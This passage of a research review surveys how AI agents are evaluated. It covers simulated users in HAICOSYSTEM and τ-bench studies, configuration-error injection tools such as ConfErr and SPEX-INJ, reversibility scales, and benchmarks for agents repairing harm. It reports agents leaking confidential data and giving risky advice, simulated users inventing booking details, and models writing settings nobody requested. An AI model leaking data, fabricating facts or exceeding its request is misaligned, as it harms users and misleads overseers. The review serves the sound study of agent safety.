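Zhou and colleagues ran every scenario with five user profiles and four models, which gave 1,840 episodes. All four models were risky in more than half of their episodes, and GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest rate, at 75 percent. Developers have since replaced these models, so the method is now more useful than the rates.

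The evaluator considers what an interaction could lead to, so it can mark an agent down for dangerous advice even if the agent never uses a tool. But the simulated users cannot use the agent's tools or see their results, and they have no device of their own, so the evaluator has to predict what would happen if a user followed the advice. It can do this fairly well when the advice is to take a dangerous dose of medicine, but much less well when the advice is to grant a permission whose effect depends on who belongs to a group.

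GPT-4o played the user, produced the results of the agent's tool calls and rated the harm. An error in GPT-4o's knowledge of how a system works could affect the simulated system and the rating in the same way, and the automated procedure would not reveal it. But the researchers checked 100 episodes by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's risk judgement in 90 percent of them.

### When the user starts giving the instructions

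In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of whether agents leak confidential data during ordinary work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, handling a refund and writing a public help page from internal records. Each institute built its own version of the test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, making 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and also graded the runs, with separate instructions for each role.

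No model was reliably both correct and safe. Between 15.0 and 58.3 percent of runs met every criterion, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. The environment made a large difference. On Singapore's six tasks, the safest model met every criterion in 58.3 percent of runs in Singapore's version of the environment but in 35.0 percent in Korea's.

The user's manner also mattered. In one task, the researchers told a simulated customer asking about a late laptop to press the agent for the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the models completed the task correctly every time but never met all the safety criteria. The third model met all of them every time. A simulated user can therefore be difficult when instructed to be, but this customer was pushing for information and had no advice to accept or reject.

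In about 5 percent of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to behave like the agent. In one technical support task about an expired access token, the agent asked the user for diagnostic information. Instead of providing it, the simulated user replied that it understood the frustration, listed two commands and asked the agent to run them and share the output.

According to Baek and colleagues, such conversations usually recovered after a few turns, and the mix-up did not seem to lower the scores. It would be a bigger problem in a test of advice, because if the user never runs a command, the system stays unchanged, and a final-state check cannot distinguish this user from one who considered the advice and refused it.

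Simulated users also made things up. In a flight-booking task, the agent said it could not find the confirmed itinerary and asked the user for the details. The simulated user invented a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and the work continued using them. In another run, the user said it would book the flight itself. Baek and colleagues saw such inventions mostly in early versions of the test and reduced them by giving the user more information about its situation.

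The report describes no tools for the simulated user, so nothing tied the user's statements to a real booking. The simulated phone in τ²-bench avoids this problem. Without a device, a simulated user could report that it had narrowed a permission that didn't exist, and a grader reading the transcript might believe it.

Baek and colleagues also left criteria about unfinished work out of the safety score. If the agent never sent an email, for example, they marked a criterion about the email's contents "not applicable". They reported how often this happened, which was up to 19.1 percent of the safety criteria for one model. Without that figure, an agent that kept failing early could look safe. The method also suits tests of advice, where an agent could look safe because its users never managed to apply its advice.

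### How 31 simulated users compared with 451 people

The simulated users in HAICOSYSTEM scored 9.1 out of 10 for believability. But a simulated user can sound natural in a transcript and still behave differently from a real customer, and two 2026 studies tested for this difference. Both used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In τ-bench, customers talk to an agent about orders or flights but cannot change anything themselves.

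Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online. (Xuhui Zhou led both this study and HAICOSYSTEM.) Each participant read a customer's situation, played that customer in a conversation with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and then rated the conversation. Three separate groups of participants covered all 165 tasks, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

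They scored the similarity between simulated and human users from 0 to 100 by averaging six parts. Four concern behaviour: style, how much information the user gives at a time, requests for clarification, and reactions to problems. The similarity for each measured habit is 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*) × 100, where *M* is the model's rate and *H* is the human rate. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeded with each kind of user, and the sixth compares the ratings after the conversation.

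| Part of the score | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings afterwards | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score of the 31. Much of the gap comes from style, which may matter little for whether someone follows advice. A customer who writes "please" less often could still press every button the agent names. Reactions to problems are more relevant, and on these the best models came close to people. But Zhou and colleagues measured those reactions by counting certain words and phrases across whole conversations, so the score does not show what a user did after the agent made a particular mistake.

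The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with a simulated user. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the user than with people. These models tended to provide complete information early and to cooperate when the agent went wrong, whereas a person might complain or leave something out. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial also did better than the human participants.

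More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The four models trained specifically to imitate people scored below most of the others, and asking models to behave more like people did not help much. When the researchers added their findings to GPT-5-mini's instructions and tested it on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The study also gives reason to question final-state checks, because participants considered the task a success in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the automatic check had failed. Faulty tasks may explain part of this disagreement, since Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems with the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. People can also be wrong about whether a task succeeded, particularly when a fix grants too much access.

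### Different models, different people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how much results depend on who or what plays the user. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on the 115 retail tasks was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing the simulated customer therefore moved the same agent's score by about 9 points, a difference that would look like a clear improvement if it were between two agents.

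The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated user in five tries to those it always completed, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50 percent. With American participants it was 45.2 percent, but the gap was larger at some levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of people on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with 39.0 percent on those it had completed in three of five tries.

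Part of the first gap is probably a statistical effect. A task that fails five times in a row may have failed partly by chance, and would sometimes succeed if rerun with the same simulated user. The drop from 60 to 39 percent is harder to explain this way, although it is based on only three tasks.

The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated users matched the second group less closely than the first. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

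Perhaps the most relevant finding for advice is that people caused a larger share of failures than simulated users did. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. With people, the user was the main source of the failure in 62.2 percent of cases and the agent in 24.5 percent. With simulated users, the user was responsible in 40.0 percent and the agent in 48.9 percent. People more often misunderstood things or did only part of what their task required. A developer who looked only at simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and pay too little attention to instructions that people find hard to follow.

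### Why obedience matters when the advice is bad

A cooperative simulated user makes an agent look better than it is on ordinary support tasks, but it also makes harm look more likely than it is when the advice is dangerous, because it doesn't refuse. In the Windows experiment, people followed bad advice on at most two-thirds of the tasks. A simulated user given the instructions from τ²-bench would probably follow it nearly every time, and that rate would be a result of its instructions.

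If the simulated user always does what the agent recommends, evaluators can find out what state a device would end up in if someone followed the advice exactly. The test is also cheap, costing an average of about 15 cents per task across the retail, airline and telecom tasks when GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. It covers the agent's advice and the resulting change to the system, but not a person's decision about whether to follow the advice.

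An obedient user can also distort comparisons between agents. Two agents might recommend opening a folder to the whole company, one with a fluent explanation and the other with contradictory reasons. An obedient user opens the folder both times, so the agents get the same score, although some people would probably reject the second agent's advice. The test also cannot show whether a warning would have stopped anyone, because an obedient user follows the advice regardless.

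Removing the instruction to obey would not solve the problem, because the simulated user would then decide with a language model's knowledge. That knowledge may include far more about firewalls than an office worker knows, so the simulated user could refuse advice that most people would accept. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers asked questions in 18.8 percent of their turns, compared with 9.8 percent for people. A user who asks more questions has more chances to notice that something is wrong. Simulated users could therefore be too willing or too reluctant to follow bad advice, depending on the model and its instructions.

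The action itself is also too easy. A participant in the Windows experiment ended up in the wrong menu, but the simulated user in τ²-bench cannot, because it grants a permission with one command that names the app and the permission. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly model the knowledge gap between experts and novices.

Neither study of simulated users was designed to test harmful advice, and the participants in both played customers and had nothing of their own at stake. No published study appears to have compared how often simulated users and people refuse dangerous technical advice. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They also recommend reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. To measure refusal, the smaller set would have to include bad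 advice, and people would need a device on which they could follow it without harm.

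## Testing what a wrong setting does to a system

Researchers have studied how a changed setting leads to damage mainly by watching operators make mistakes on a test service, and by deliberately putting mistakes into configuration files and recording how the software responded. Both methods are older than AI agents, and researchers designed them mainly to study software that stops working properly rather than data exposed to the wrong people.

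### Operators at work on a test service

Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004), in *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, built an auction website modelled on eBay and asked 21 volunteers to maintain and repair it. The site had two web servers, five application servers and a database. A program imitated customers by sending 200 requests a second, about a third of what the site could handle.

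Fourteen of the volunteers were graduate students, five were professional programmers and two ran computer systems for the researchers' department. The researchers classed five volunteers as experts, five as intermediate and eleven as novices. Each volunteer received written instructions and a diagram of the site, and could watch its throughput (the rate at which it handled requests) on a live display. The researchers recorded every command and its result.

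| Task | Operators | Average time | One of the mistakes, and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an application server | 14 | 1 hour | Left two identical server names in a file; throughput fell by about 50 or 90 percent |
| Move the database to a faster machine | 8 | 2 hours 20 minutes | Set no password for the database's main account; almost anyone could have controlled it |
| Upgrade a web server | 5 | 2 hours | Pointed the new version at the old version's files; it would fail if someone deleted them |
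| Repair a misconfigured web server after a crash | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes | Changed unrelated settings; in one case throughput fell to zero |
| Repair application servers that had stopped responding | 4 | 1 hour 30 minutes | Write-protected the database's files; no effect until the next restart |
| Find a disk fault | 4 | 34 minutes for the one who found it; 2 hours for the rest | Changed a port number; two application servers became unreachable |

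The volunteers made 42 mistakes in 43 sessions. Of these, 24 were misconfigurations and 14 were incorrect software restarts. Nineteen mistakes reduced throughput immediately. Experts also made mistakes in many of their sessions, partly because they did most of the hardest tasks.

Some operators made mistakes by following advice from the software. While looking for the cause of the crash, they read log messages, such as one suggesting that they increase a setting called "MaxClients", and followed them "without further reasoning". Error messages also influenced the operator who changed the port number. People were therefore acting on bad suggestions from software long before AI assistants existed. But Nagaraja and colleagues did not count how many operators read such a message and ignored it, so the experiment doesn't show how often operators follow them.

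### What a validation step caught

Nagaraja and colleagues also built a system that checks an operator's work before customers depend on it. The operator changes a server that is cut off from the live site. The system sends recorded or copied customer requests to that server and compares its replies with those of a server known to work. If the replies match for long enough, the operator can put the changed server into service.

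To test this system, the researchers replayed 40 of the 42 mistakes. It caught 22 of the 29 that had an immediate effect but only 4 of the 11 latent errors, and those four only when it tested a new application server together with the web servers that were supposed to send it requests. Nagaraja and colleagues assume it would also have caught the two mistakes they could not replay, for a total of 28 of 42, or about two-thirds.

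They estimate that testing on a separate copy of the site would have caught only 17 of the mistakes. Operators often have to change settings again when they move to the live site, and can make a new mistake then. In eight further sessions, operators used the validation system themselves, and it caught six of nine mistakes.

Comparing replies is a good way to find a server that gives wrong answers or none, but it is much less suited to finding excessive access. A database without a password gives the same replies to ordinary requests as a protected one.

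### Injecting human mistakes with ConfErr

Sessions with operators take hours and are hard to repeat exactly. *ConfErr* (Keller, Upadhyaya and Candea, 2008) presented a tool that generates configuration mistakes automatically. It needs a working set of configuration files, software that can read and write their format, a description of the errors to make, and a short test of the program that uses the files.

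The errors ConfErr injects are based on a psychological model that divides human mistakes into three levels. Slips in routine work, such as typing errors, make up about 60 percent of human errors in general. Another 30 percent come from applying a familiar rule where it does not fit, such as using one database's settings in another. The remaining 10 percent occur when someone has to reason about an unfamiliar system and misunderstands it.

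The tool imitates typing errors by leaving out, adding, swapping or replacing characters, and it uses a keyboard layout to choose plausible wrong keys. It can also delete, duplicate or move whole settings, or break rules specific to one kind of software. After each change, it starts the program and runs the test. The program may fail to start, start but fail the test, or pass.

In one published example, ConfErr dropped a digit from "max_fsm_pages", a setting in the PostgreSQL database, changing it from 153600 to 15600. PostgreSQL requires this number to be at least 16 times another setting, "max_fsm_relations", so the new value breaks the rule whenever "max_fsm_relations" is above 975. PostgreSQL shut down immediately with a message explaining the rule, so the mistake could do no further damage and was easy to correct.

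The table shows what happened when Keller and colleagues deleted settings and put typing errors into the names and values of others.

| Software | Errors injected | Found at startup | Found by the test | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 327 | 270 (83%) | 1 | 56 (17%) |
| PostgreSQL | 98 | 76 (78%) | 0 | 22 (22%) |
| Apache | 120 | 46 (38%) | 6 (5%) | 68 (57%) |

Some undetected errors were harmless. PostgreSQL and Apache, for example, ignore capitalisation in the names of settings, so a wrong capital letter there changes nothing. Other errors could cause trouble later. MySQL accepted "1M0", presumably a mistyped "10M", because it stopped reading after the "M".

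The two databases also differed in a way the overall rates don't show. When Keller and colleagues put typing errors only into values, PostgreSQL caught more than 75 percent of the errors in almost 45 percent of its settings. MySQL caught less than 25 percent in about the same share of its settings. These versions are nearly two decades old, so the comparison illustrates the method but is not a guide to either product today.

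ConfErr tested the databases by creating a table, filling it and reading from it, and it tested Apache by downloading a page. Such simple tests would miss excessive access too.

### Injecting errors that break the software's own rules

ConfErr starts from the mistakes people tend to make, while Xu and colleagues generated settings that break the software's own rules, which their tool SPEX had inferred from source code. A second tool, SPEX-INJ, put each wrong setting into a configuration file, started the program and ran its developers' tests. It then searched the logs for a message that identified the setting, its value or its place in the file. If it found none, it reported a weakness.

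For instance, OpenLDAP has a setting called "index_intlen" with a valid range of 4 to 255, and SPEX-INJ set it to 300. OpenLDAP changed the value to 255 without telling the user, and the manual did not mention the limit. A user who needed 300 would have had no reason to suspect that the program was using 255.

The 743 weaknesses that the researchers reported fall into five groups.

| Reaction | Weaknesses | Example |
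|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | 26 | MySQL received a folder where it needed a file, and crashed |
| Stops without identifying the setting | 35 | Apache received too high a limit on threads and reported only that it could not allocate memory |
| Runs but fails a test | 83 | MySQL's minimum word length was above its maximum, and searches returned wrong results |
| Silently changes the value | 378 | OpenLDAP replaced 300 with 255 |
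| Silently ignores the setting | 221 | PostgreSQL ignored one setting because another was switched off |

About 81 percent of the weaknesses are in the two silent groups, in which the software passed its developers' tests, so passing those tests was weak evidence that the program was using the user's settings. Unclear messages also cause trouble outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues found that insufficient feedback affected 112 of their 772 real cases (14.5 percent).

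SPEX-INJ counts a setting as an error only if it breaks a rule in the code. To see how many real problems fit that definition, Xu and colleagues looked at past cases from four of the systems and estimated that their tools could have helped avoid 24 to 38 percent of them. In another 18 to 38 percent, depending on the system, the setting broke no rule but did not do what the user wanted.

Many dangerous permissions belong to that last group. Opening a folder to the whole company is a valid setting, so SPEX-INJ probably wouldn't generate it. The tool also measures how well software reports a mistake, which is only loosely related to how much damage the mistake does. It counts a crash with a vague message as a weakness, but not an exposed folder that breaks no rule.

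### How long the harm lasts and how far it reaches

To measure how long harm lasted, an evaluator needs three times: when someone changed the setting, when somebody noticed the problem, and when the system was safe again. People often notice an outage soon after the change that caused it. In Nagaraja and colleagues' experiment, one operator fixed a mistake after 10 minutes and another after 45. Both knew they had just changed something and could see the throughput, which probably made mistakes easier to notice than they would be at work. Even so, the operator who put the database on the slower of two disks never noticed the mistake.

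Latent errors can last much longer than a short experiment, so an experiment that creates one cannot show how long it would last in a real organisation.

Published incidents give some idea of how much damage a wrong setting can do. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* reports that a misconfiguration in 2009 took down Sweden's entire ".se" internet domain for more than an hour and affected almost a million computers. It also describes one that made Microsoft's Azure cloud unavailable to customers in western Europe for over two hours. An error in the system that translates internet names into addresses stopped Microsoft's MSN hosting services worldwide for 24 hours, according to Keller and colleagues.

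These were outages. For an exposure, Liu and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured Microsoft email server that left the data of 20,600 accounts without password protection in 2023. They don't say how long the data was open. For the Meta incident, the duration is public but the number of people with access is not. Evaluators need to know how large an exposure was, how long it lasted, and whether anyone looked at the data. Large incidents are more likely to become public, so none of these figures describes a typical misconfiguration.

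### Whether the change can be undone

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an AI agent's action is fully reversible when someone has a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Restoring an old permission can meet the first two conditions, but not the third if an outsider has already read the files.

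Their scale has five classes, from R0 to R4. R0 covers actions that only read information. R1 requires exact restoration, while R2 allows a small remaining difference that the responsible person accepts. By default, R3 applies to destructive changes that stay within a closed system. R4 includes intentionally disclosing information to outsiders, even if someone can delete the message afterwards, and any action the classifier does not recognise.

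Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else makes a change before the repair. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the two versions kept edits to separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created could also delete a row that another user had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so checking only for a return to the original state would miss the loss of that row.

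Assigning the classes takes judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 ratings with help from an AI system and agreed with the draft on 75 of them, or 51 percent. Where he disagreed, he usually gave the action a higher class, partly because people can differ over which side effects to include. The scale gives evaluators clear questions to ask about a change, but its scores are not yet dependable.

### How well agents repair harm

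Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, tested whether agents can repair damage. They wrote 50 tasks that begin with a computer in a harmful state, such as exposed data, a running malicious program or a misconfigured component. In one task, an agent has posted a link to sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. To repair this, the agent deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the link in the right channel and informs the people concerned.

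People then compared pairs of complete repairs and chose the better one. The researchers had also trained a small model on human preferences and used it to choose between repair plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the small model had an estimated 67 percent chance of being preferred to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. This figure only compares the two versions and does not measure how often either fully repaired the damage.

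People also disagreed about what a good repair is. When two people independently compared 130 pairs of written plans, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall, raters preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans to more thorough ones. That preference could be risky after a permission error, because a quick repair may close the folder without anyone finding out who opened it.

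Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check in *Lost in Recovery*. They took tasks that an agent had completed, let a model put the computer into a wrong state partway through, and tested whether the agent could restore the earlier state. A repair counted only if the screen looked right and the remaining steps of the original task still produced the original result. The researchers added the second condition because a configuration file can change while the screen stays the same.

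Agents rarely restored the earlier state when they continued the task without further instructions. Their success rate rose more than tenfold when they received explicit instructions to recover and information about the state to restore. The check would still miss a leftover permission that does not affect the remaining steps or the screen.

Both tests also give the agent information that may be missing after bad advice. Li and colleagues assume someone has already detected the harm, and Bang and colleagues tell the agent what state to restore. A person who follows an agent's advice and sees the expected result may not know that anything needs repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among them and finds that even fewer can reverse effects outside their own records.

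### Errors that come from AI

No published experiment appears to have taken wrong settings from an AI system's advice, applied them to a running service and measured the damage. The closest work covers parts of that sequence. Lit and colleagues had people change real Windows settings on a chatbot's bad advice and studied their trust and actions, but did not test what an intruder could then have done.

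Other researchers have used language models to produce errors or repair them. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) uses a model to generate faults for OpenStack, a system for running clouds, but these are deliberate faults in program code, not mistaken advice. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026), models correct configuration files for Kubernetes, which manages applications across many machines. A correction counts as successful if the file is valid and scanners no longer report a problem, so the score does not measure the file's effect on a running system.

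Tests based on human mistakes may be a poor substitute for tests based on models' mistakes, because the two kinds of mistake seem to differ. *Doc2CI* (2026) examined model-written files that control how software is automatically built and tested. Invalid files made up 19.6 percent of the problems with medium-sized models but 7.7 percent with large ones. The large models more often wrote valid files that meant the wrong thing or contained settings nobody had asked for.

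If advice on other settings follows the same pattern, ConfErr's typing errors would represent it badly, and the share of them that software catches at startup would probably overstate how much wrong advice it catches. Typing errors would still matter when a person copies the advice by hand, since that person can add a mistake to the agent's.
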